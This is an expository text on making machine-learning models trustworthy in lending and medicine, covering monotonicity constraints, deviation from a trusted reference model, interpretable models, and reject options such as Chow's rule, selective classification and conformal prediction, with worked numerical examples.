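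When the software considers a split on delinquencies, it rejects the split if the group with more delinquencies would get a lower number. Later splits inside the two groups could still break the order, so the software also passes limits down to them. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how the LightGBM library did this at the time. If a split produces 0.3 and 0.6, every later leaf on the low side has to stay at or below the midpoint, 0.45, and every later leaf on the high side has to stay at or above it.

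The midpoint rule is safe but stricter than necessary, as an example adapted from Auguste and colleagues to credit shows. The software next divides the applicants with many delinquencies into renters, who get 0.5, and homeowners, who get 0.8. It then reaches homeowners with few delinquencies, whose true value is 0.7. The midpoint rule caps their prediction at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues' faster alternative caps it at 0.5, the lowest value among applicants with many delinquencies. Their slower method compares homeowners only with homeowners, so the cap is 0.8 and the leaf gets the correct 0.7.

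On census data about who earns more than $50,000, their best method reduced LightGBM's prediction loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the best point. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* warns of a different problem in that library, another popular one: with some settings, the constraints can rule out every available split and leave the trees too shallow. So when a constraint appears to reduce accuracy, the software may be responsible for some of the loss.

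A lattice model is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that ordering adjacent entries is both necessary and sufficient for monotonicity. The two-feature loan formula happens to be a table of this kind, if delinquencies run from zero to four:

| Utilisation | No delinquencies | Four delinquencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 18% |
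| 100% | 12% | 68% |

The applicant with 80% utilisation and two delinquencies lies four fifths of the way down the table and halfway across, and interpolation gives her 34%, as before. Both rows rise from left to right and both columns rise from top to bottom, so these four comparisons prove the property for every input in between. Training can impose the same inequalities. But a table with two entries per feature needs $D \cdot 2^{D-1}$ comparisons to constrain all $D$ features, which is 32 for the bank's four features and more than ten million for 20.

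A neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs, passes them through a fixed curve called an activation, and repeats this over several layers. If no weight is negative and the activation never falls, the network's output never falls when an input rises. ReLU, a very common activation, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain that a ReLU network with no negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It could not represent a risk that climbs until utilisation reaches 70% and then levels off. They prove that four layers with no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. Each layer reverses the direction of the relationship, and the four reversals cancel out, but they allow the curve to flatten as well as steepen.

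Liu and colleagues keep an ordinary architecture and verify the network after training. They penalise negative slopes at random inputs during training, which discourages violations without excluding them. A solver then looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range $\mathcal{X}$:

$$U = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X},\ \ell \in \alpha} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_\ell}$$

where $\alpha$ is the set of features with constraints. If $U \ge 0$, they have a proof. Otherwise they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. With 100 neurons in the first layer, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but exact solutions become impractical for much larger problems. For deeper networks they certify the layers two at a time, a stricter test that some monotone networks would fail.

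### Limits and overrides after prediction

A bank can also leave the model alone and act on its outputs. An output limit keeps the number within a range, such as never reporting a risk below 1%. An override rule replaces the output when some condition holds, such as refusing everyone with more than five delinquencies. Both work with any black box, and anyone can verify them by reading a few lines of code. (Reject options need separate treatment.)

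Neither makes the model more sensible where the rule doesn't apply, and an override can undo one of the model's guarantees. Suppose the bank treats any utilisation above 100% as a reporting error and uses the model's estimate for 30% utilisation instead. An applicant with two delinquencies then has an estimated risk of 40% at full utilisation and 19% at 101%. The model is still monotone, but the system that decides about loans isn't, so a proof about the model is incomplete until someone has checked the rules around it.

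### What a constraint costs

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries and the same training and test cases for each pair of models. His main measure is the relative loss in AUC, another name for AUROC, which here shows how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters:

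$$\mathrm{PoM} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{monotone}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%$$

He also reports the relative increase in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the actual outcome. As a diagnostic, he trained a set of models with every constraint reversed. In these models, for example, more missed payments could never raise the estimated risk. The table shows averages across the three libraries, except in the last column, which covers only XGBoost.

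| Dataset | Cases | Features with constraints | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score | Loss of AUC, constraints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
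| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. On the Polish data, the AUC understates the loss. Only 4.7% of those companies went bankrupt, and the constrained models lost between 13.6% and 16.4% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model finds such rare cases. The increase in the Brier score also matters for a bank that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, because that policy relies on the probability itself and not just on the ranking.

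Koklev suspects that the Polish models lost performance because they had many constraints relative to the amount of data. He may be right, but these were also the only models of companies rather than individual borrowers, and five datasets are too few to tell which explanation is correct. He also chose constraints that were likely to reduce performance only slightly, since he checked each direction against the training data and left ambiguous features, such as age, unconstrained. A lender that has to adopt a constraint regardless of the data might see a larger loss.

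The way a network enforces the constraint can matter more than these differences. In a comparison by Sartor and colleagues, methods that all guarantee monotonicity ranged from 75% to 94% accuracy on a heart disease dataset. Their tests didn't include an unconstrained network, so they don't show how the guarantee itself affected accuracy.

### What a constraint leaves open

A model that outputs 5% for everybody satisfies every monotonicity constraint, and it is useless. So the guarantee says nothing about accuracy.

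Monotonicity guarantees little about fairness either. Liu and colleagues justify it partly on fairness grounds, since a university shouldn't admit one student over another who is identical except for a higher test score. But a model could add ten points to the estimated risk of everyone in a particular neighbourhood and still be monotone in income, because the constraint only limits how an applicant's estimated risk changes when her income changes and the rest of her file stays the same. A constraint can even protect an unfair pattern. Researchers using the Florida data commonly require that the predicted risk of reoffending never fall as prior convictions rise. If courts convict one group more often for the same conduct, the model can't correct for this by giving a lower risk to someone with more convictions and an otherwise identical record.

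The last column of the table shows how much a wrong constraint can hurt performance. If risk really rises with missed payments but the constraint only allows predicted risk to fall, often the best the model can do is ignore the feature. This probably explains why the drop was so large on Give Me Some Credit, where the constraints cover six of the ten features. Real mistakes are usually subtler than a reversed sign. XGBoost's documentation gives an artificial example in which the outcome generally rises with a feature but oscillates on the way. The constrained model captures the trend but misses the oscillation, and more data can't fix this because the constraint excludes the true relationship.

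### Distance from a trusted model

Some failures are hard to rule out with a list of constraints, because nobody thought of them. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose comparing the new model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe, such as a long-established scorecard. The maximum deviation is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}}\ D\bigl(f(x),\, f_0(x)\bigr)$$

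where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\mathcal{C}$, the certification set, contains every input that the model might conceivably meet. It should include cases that are very unlikely but possible, so the likelihood of a case plays no role.

Suppose the bank wants to replace its long-used scorecard, $f_0 = 2 + 15u + 10d$, with the two-feature formula $f = 2 + 10u + 4d + 10ud$. For the applicant with 80% utilisation and two delinquencies, both give exactly 34%. For the typical applicant, the formula gives 5% and the scorecard 6.5%. Testing only these two files would miss a much larger difference elsewhere. The difference is $f - f_0 = 10ud - 5u - 6d$, and over all files with up to four delinquencies it is largest in absolute value for someone with four delinquencies and no utilisation. The formula gives that person 18% and the scorecard 42%. If the certification set stops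 at two delinquencies, the maximum difference falls from 24 percentage points to 12, so a reported maximum means little unless the report also states which files it covers.

The largest deviation also may not matter most. The bank refuses anyone above 15%, so it would refuse the person with four delinquencies under either model. For someone with full utilisation and no delinquencies, the formula gives 12% and the scorecard 17%. The gap is only five points, but the bank would accept this person under the formula and refuse them under the scorecard.

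How much anyone can prove depends on the kind of model. The calculation is exact when the model and its reference are both decision trees, because each tree's output is constant within a leaf and software can compare every pair of overlapping leaves. It is also exact for linear models and for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, if the reference is a tree or, under mild further assumptions, another additive model. The software finds the extreme of each curve separately and adds the results.

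For random forests and boosted trees, a search over combinations of leaves gives lower and upper bounds on the maximum deviation. The search can stop at any time and still give both bounds, which get closer together the longer it runs. On the US census data, the upper bound for a random forest fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging more trees made the model smoother.

With query access alone, Wei and colleagues can only bound the likely gap between the largest deviation found so far and the true maximum, and the bound depends on smoothness assumptions that queries can't confirm. Even for two interpretable models made of smooth pieces, the general bound shrinks in proportion to $q^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $q$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of features. Halving it takes 64 times as many queries with four features and 4,096 times as many with ten, which is too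 slow for the bound to serve as a certificate for most black boxes.

The main case study uses US mortgage applications. The reference model is a small decision tree that experts are assumed to have approved. The candidate is an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model whose curves are fitted by boosting. Compared with the tree, the candidate rated applicants most favourably when their debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low probability of approval, while the candidate raised its prediction substantially because they had requested preapproval. An expert might well agree with the tree's prediction.

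At the opposite extreme, the tree gave everyone in one broad group a 65.2% probability of approval. The candidate model gave much lower probabilities to members of that group with an income of at most $28,500, debt payments at 52% of income, and a loan as large as the value of the property. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert could reasonably prefer the candidate here. They therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, and advise against choosing models by minimising it. The inputs that produce the maximum deviation are at least as useful as its size. On the census data, for example, they helped reveal an implausible dip in one curve for people who reported capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759.

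### The case for models people can read

The calculation is exact for the sort of models that Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Her best-known argument is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced the model perfectly could replace it. She is right about explanations that offer a simpler model as a stand-in for the original. If the simpler model disagrees with the original on a tenth of cases, a user who can't tell which tenth has reason to doubt all of them. But the argument doesn't hold for all explanations. A proof that two features guarantee a refusal is true of the model without reproducing it, and so is a correctly computed Shapley value, once its meaning is clear.

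Her case is stronger without that claim. If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, the black box brings problems and no benefit. A readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to estimate how faithful the explanation is. The bank can describe how it reached a score without sampling intervals, a reference profile or a choice of metric, though it still needs a rule for choosing the principal reasons. An applicant can recompute her own score and notice a wrong input. An outside examiner can look for faults that nobody has named in advance, which attributions often fail to reveal. So Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

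She argues that such a model often exists when the data are tabular and the features meaningful. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. In her example from the Florida records, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score based on a long questionnaire. More sophisticated methods gain little on these data. The nine that Sartor and colleagues compare all score between 67.8% and 69.5%.

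The wider evidence mostly supports her. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models with common black boxes on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But according to Koklev, an earlier benchmark of 41 algorithms on eight retail credit datasets found that ensembles ranked borrowers better than traditional techniques such as logistic regression. These findings are compatible, because additive models can fit curved relationships that logistic regression can't. In the mortgage study, too, logistic regression did no better than the small reference tree, so Wei and colleagues turned to an additive model.

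### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous example in favour of readable models comes from the 1990s, when researchers in the United States built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk. The researchers judged the neural network too dangerous to use, since it might have learned this pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

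Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model that also allowed interactions between pairs of features. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest's 0.85. An expert could see the asthma effect in the model, along with similar effects for other conditions such as heart disease, and could remove or redraw a curve that looked wrong.

Someone who suspected the asthma effect could also have found it in the neural network by switching the asthma entry on and off in patients' records and comparing the outputs. The readable model helped because it showed the effect without anyone having to suspect it first, but a doctor still had to recognise that the effect was misleading. A curve shows what a model computes but not why the pattern exists, and a misleading effect that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed.

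A monotonicity constraint wouldn't have fully solved the problem either. The hospital could have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, but the model might then have learned the same pattern from a related feature, such as asthma medication. The constraint would also have made the model worse at predicting deaths, since asthma patients did die less often under the care they received. The error was using a prediction about treated patients to decide whom to treat, and no property of the model alone could have prevented that.

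### A defence of post hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them. It points out that people rely on human experts even though experts often can't describe how they really reached a judgment. This is true, but patients trust a radiologist mainly for her training and record, and much less for the reasons she gives for one diagnosis. The comparison therefore supports testing a black box thoroughly at least as much as it supports explaining it.

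Their better argument is about what they call functional understanding. Scientists use idealised models that are literally false but still help people make predictions. Similarly, a doctor who can anticipate how a diagnosis would change with different inputs understands something useful about the system, even if she knows nothing about how it works inside. They cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made people better at such predictions. But an idealisation is useful only where its errors are small, and an attribution can have the wrong sign for the very change a doctor is considering. Explanations meant to give functional understanding therefore still need to be faithful, but only about the changes that matter for the decision.

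Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can give doctors evidence to justify a decision, particularly with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail. They report that saliency maps improved radiologists' accuracy in one study, though the evidence on how explanations affect decisions is mixed. More generally, they reject the idea that a single solution should fix every problem with black boxes. None of these arguments is a reason for a hospital to choose a black box with explanations over an equally accurate model that its doctors can read, but they do matter when no such model is available.

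A model that adds up a separate curve for each pixel will fail on medical images, because a tumour can appear in many places and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues worked with 5,606 chest X-rays and guaranteed that the predicted probability of disease never falls as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations rises. The image went through an 18-layer network, and retraining that network along with the rest of the model raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%. The improvement therefore came from the part nobody can interpret, and the guarantee doesn't cover how that part processes the image. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify a classification by showing similar parts of training images, but a person still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

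With tabular data, a lender can test Rudin's condition directly by training a readable model and a black box on the same cases and estimating the gap in accuracy, with an interval around it. This would usually give a clear answer on a large portfolio, but it may not on a small one. Koklev's test set for German credit had only 300 cases, and the interval for the effect of constraints on XGBoost's AUC ran from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. A comparison between a readable model and a black box would be about as uncertain there, so the choice would depend on which side has to prove its case. Since applicants are harmed by errors that nobody can see, it seems reasonable to ask the lender to prove that it needs the black box.

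## When should a model decline to decide?

A model with constraints, or one simple enough to read, still answers every case, including those where it does little better than guessing. A reject option lets the model withhold some of those answers. A model could avoid every error by never answering, so a hospital that wants a reject option has to decide how many cases it will refer to a person to avoid one error.

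### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes how errors fall as rejections rise and gives the best rejection rule, which follows from comparing expected costs.

Suppose a model estimates the probability $p$ that a patient has a disease. A missed disease costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, a referral to a specialist costs $r$, and a correct answer costs nothing. Clearing the patient then has an expected cost of $Mp$, diagnosing the disease costs $F(1-p)$ on average, and referring costs $r$ whatever $p$ is. Referral is the cheapest option when $r$ is below both of the other costs, which means

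$$\frac{r}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{F}$$

If a hospital rates the harm of a missed disease as 10, a false alarm as 1 and a referral as 0.5, it should refer patients whose probability of disease is between 0.05 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of diagnosing | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 8% | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.5 | Refer |
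| 30% | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 70% | 7.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

The patient with an 8% probability of disease is 92% likely to be healthy, so a hospital that referred only patients on whom the model was less than 90% sure would clear her. She needs a specialist because missing the disease would be so costly. The referral range also depends on the cost of a referral, and no patient should be referred if that cost exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. The cost has to include the specialist's own mistakes, which depend on who receives the case. It can also vary between patients, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows.

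If either error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the limits become $c$ and $1-c$. With more than two possible answers, the usual form of Chow's rule is to withhold the output when the highest probability is below $1-c$.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 8% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 8% have the disease, and likewise for every other value. Suppose a miscalibrated model gives 4% to 1,000 patients, of whom 8% are ill. The hospital clears them all and misses 80 cases, at a cost of 800, when referring everyone would have cost 500. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

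The probabilities don't have to be right everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each limit the probability falls. For this hospital, an estimate of 80% leads to the same decision as the true probability of 95%. Another option is to ignore the theoretical limits and choose the two thresholds that gave the lowest total cost on labelled cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a related approach for users who can't assign costs to their errors, and limits the rejection rates instead.

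A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of patients have the disease and the model assigns every patient a 10% risk, it is perfectly calibrated, but Chow's rule refers everybody.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a model with a reject option, which researchers call a selective classifier. Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer, $g(x)$ its confidence score and $t$ the threshold below which it withholds the answer. Then

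$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\bigl(g(X) \ge t\bigr), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P\bigl(h(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge t\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies gives a risk-coverage curve. The table shows five points on an invented curve for 1,000 patients. The last column is for an ideal model that makes the same 100 mistakes at full coverage but withholds all of them before withholding any correct answer.

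| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Ideal selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 76 | 8% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 0% |

At full coverage, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. With a useful confidence score, risk falls as coverage falls. If risk stays the same, the hospital might as well choose patients for referral at random. If it rises, the model is wrong more often when it is more confident.

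Extra referrals prevent fewer errors per patient as coverage falls. When coverage drops from 100% to 80%, the hospital refers 200 patients and prevents 60 errors, so 30% of those patients would have received a wrong answer. The next 300 referrals prevent 30 errors, or one for every ten patients, and the 300 after that prevent only six. If a referral is 15% as bad as an error, the hospital should make the first 200 referrals but not the next 300.

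These figures treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. If the hospital gives them weights of 10 and 1, it should plot the average weighted error per decided case instead. It should also compare models at the coverage it intends to use, because two curves can cross, and the model that scores better on a summary such as the area under the curve may do worse at that coverage. The far left of any curve is unreliable because it is based on very few cases.

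### Why selective classifiers fall short of the ideal

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap between a selective classifier's real curve and the ideal one to five causes. Some cases are inherently unpredictable, so even the best possible model would get them wrong. The model may be too simple to learn the true pattern. Its confidence score may rank the cases in the wrong order. A small test set adds random error. The last cause is practical faults, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

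The first cause makes the ideal unreachable in most medical and credit data. Two borrowers with identical files can have different luck, and no score based on those files can predict which one will lose their job. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benchmark itself, and a hospital shouldn't expect to close that part by buying a better model.

Rabanser and Papernot present the five causes as terms that add up to an upper limit on the gap, but their formula for the second term is wrong as printed. If a patient has a 1% probability of disease and the model correctly answers "healthy", the formula gives an error of 0.98. The five causes are still a helpful checklist, and the experiments support dividing the gap this way without relying on that formula.

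In those experiments, noisier labels and weaker models both widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot also compared ways of scoring confidence for three sizes of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a trained network, clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) reduced the gap most.

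This happens because selective risk depends on the order of the cases. Suppose a model is 90% confident about one patient and 80% confident about another, but its answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time and its answers at 80% confidence are right 95% of the time. Recalibration that only stretches or compresses the scale might change these scores to 80% and 75%. The less reliable answer still ranks first, so accepting any given number of cases selects the same ones as before. (Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two categories.) An ensemble can reorder the cases because its average confidence drops where the five networks disagree. Some calibration methods, such as histogram binning, make the order worse by giving the same score to every case in a wide range, so the choice among those cases becomes random.

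Recalibration still matters to a hospital that uses Chow's rule, because the hospital needs correct probabilities to find the right point on the curve. It needs a score that ranks patients better to improve the curve itself.

To test whether a model's ranking of cases by confidence can be improved, a hospital can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, a better ranking is possible. Rabanser and Papernot found that, among the methods they compared, only ensembles and self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain cases during training, reliably predicted their own errors. The test requires labelled cases but no access to the first model's internals, so it works on a black box.

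### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides rejections into two types, based on why the model is unreliable on a case. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model can't recover the right answer from the features, either because similar patients have different outcomes or because the model is too simple. More training data of the same kind often won't help. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a reading from a broken sensor or a type of patient the hospital has never treated.

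Suppose a model estimates the probability of disease from a single blood reading $x$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-5)}}$$

and all of its many training patients had readings between 2 and 8. A score for ambiguity is the expected cost of the better of the two automatic answers, which is the smaller of $10p$ and $1-p$ with the costs used earlier. A score for novelty is the distance to the nearest training patient.

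| Reading | Estimated probability | Ambiguity score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 0.73 | close to 0 |
| 20 | over 99.999% | close to 0 | 12 |

The hospital should refer the first patient because her ambiguity score is above 0.5. She resembles many other patients, so a novelty score alone would miss her. The second reading is probably a machine fault, but Chow's rule would still result in a diagnosis of the disease because the formula gives more confident predictions the further a reading is from 5. Only the novelty score would flag this reading, so a hospital needs both scores, with a threshold for each.

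Many familiar models, including logistic regression, decision trees and ordinary neural networks, learn how the outcome depends on the features, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that they contain no information about how common a combination of features is. A separate filter can add this information by measuring distances to the training data, estimating how densely the data fill a region, or drawing a boundary around them.

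Such a filter works with any black box because it never uses the model's output. But building one requires the training data or similar data, and a vendor that keeps its model secret may refuse to share its data. The filter also doesn't account for how accurate the model is on a given case. If an applicant's income is far above any in the bank's records, the filter will refer her case because it is novel, even though the prediction that she will repay may be safe.

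### Thresholds with a finite-sample guarantee

A hospital that picks a threshold has to estimate the selective risk from a limited number of cases. Suppose it applies the model to a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training, and the model accepts 500 of them and gets five wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value $b$ that solves

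$$\sum_{j=0}^{5} \binom{500}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{500-j} = 0.05$$

which is about 2.1%. If the true error rate were that high, the hospital would see five errors or fewer only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and it requires no assumption about how the model works.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses this bound to choose thresholds for language models, though the calculation is the same for any classifier. It also gives a simpler bound, Hoeffding's, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2 \times 500)}$ to the observed rate. For these 500 cases Hoeffding's bound is 6.5%, which is looser than the exact bound, so the exact version is worth the small extra effort.

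The number of accepted cases limits how low an error rate anyone can certify. Even with no errors, the hospital needs 149 accepted cases before the upper bound falls to 2%.

The 2.1% bound holds if the hospital fixed the threshold in advance. If it tries 50 thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it will tend to choose one that did well on these cases partly by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance that the bound fails by the number of thresholds. This leaves 0.1% for each of the 50 and raises the upper bound for five errors in 500 to about 3.3%.

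Dong and Shinnou's theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides by the number of thresholds. Their pseudocode omits the division and tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, so software that follows it doesn't have the guarantee they prove.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. The search tries a threshold in the middle of the range, moves towards higher or lower coverage depending on the result, and repeats. With 1,000 calibration cases it needs about ten steps. Dividing 5% by ten gives an upper bound of 2.8% in the example. This bound is slightly optimistic, because the usual argument for dividing assumes thresholds fixed beforehand, while the search chooses each one after seeing earlier results on the same cases.

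*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a more general procedure. For each threshold, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the risk is above the target. The p-value is small if the calibration results would be surprising under that hypothesis. The procedure then approves thresholds using any method that limits the probability of approving even one whose risk is above the target. The user can choose any approved threshold, and would normally take the one with the highest coverage. The risk can be an average loss instead of an error rate, so a hospital can give missed diseases more weight than false alarms.

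In one such method, the hospital lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before it sees the results, tests each at the full 5% instead of dividing the 5% among them, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the strictest thresholds accept so few cases that they may fail even without errors, so the list has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to be able to pass.

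All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, which for a lender can fail from the first day. A bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved, so a calibration set of past borrowers leaves out many of the people the model has to assess.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the true one with a stated probability. To achieve 90% with 999 calibration cases:

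1. Score each calibration case by how badly its true answer fits the model. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold, because $(999+1) \times 0.9 = 900$.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.7, the set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a scan 55% for a tumour, 35% for a cyst and 10% for healthy tissue, the set is {tumour, cyst}. Unlike a plain rejection, this set rules out healthy tissue, though it still leaves the diagnosis open.

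If the new case comes from the same population as the 999, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 900th or lower. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a reject option for questions with two possible answers. The model decides when the set contains exactly one answer and withholds its output when the set contains both or neither. The error rate among the decided cases is then

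$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single answer})}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate, 10% in the example. A set with both answers is never wrong, so the failures have to occur among the empty sets and the single answers. If 60% of patients get a single answer and 2% get an empty set, the error rate among the decided cases is $(10\% - 2\%)/60\% = 13.3\%$. A hospital that reads "90% guaranteed" as a promise about the diagnoses it actually receives would be mistaken.

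Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that a user can estimate $\sigma$ from new cases without knowing the true answers, by counting the empty sets and the sets with a single answer. The estimate is noisy when few cases get a single answer. The formula is exact only in a version of the method that is given the true answer after each case. With a fixed calibration set, the real failure rate differs somewhat from $\varepsilon$, typically by no more than two percentage points when the set has 999 cases.

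They also found that a user can't always choose the rejection rate. On data about which chemicals biodegrade, a simple nearest-neighbour method settled on one answer in at most about 40% of cases, whatever the setting, and left the rest undecided.

They interpret a set with both answers as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty. This makes sense when the score measures distance, since a very unusual patient is far from both ill and healthy patients. The interpretation fails for the common score in step 1. If the threshold is 0.4, an answer needs a probability of at least 60% to enter the set, so an ambiguous case, such as a patient with a 50% probability of illness, gets an empty set. The blood reading of 20 would get a single, confident answer with this score.

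The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases and may not hold for a particular person or group. If prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, but for only 45% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each category, which guarantees the rate within each category but not for an individual, however many categories there are. The categories can be groups of people or the true answers themselves, so a hospital could let the sets miss the true answer for 1% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. Each category needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

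### Accuracy gaps between groups

Averages can hide the same problem in ordinary selective classifiers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each dataset, the correct answer was correlated with an attribute the model should ignore, and the researchers grouped the examples by every combination of answer and attribute. For the X-rays, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for medical devices and miss the fluid in patients without them. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

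As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage did much worse. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, that group's accuracy fell. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which asks how two sentences are logically related, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell to 50%, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

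Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 withholds any answer the model is less than 88% sure of. The table shows the effect of this threshold on three invented groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

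| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at threshold 1 | Accuracy at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the last group, the model is usually wrong, and its confident answers are wrong even more often. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

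The middle group's error rate falls by less than half, while the first group's falls by almost nine tenths. To judge such cases, Jones and colleagues compare each model with a reference that has the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions, spread over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

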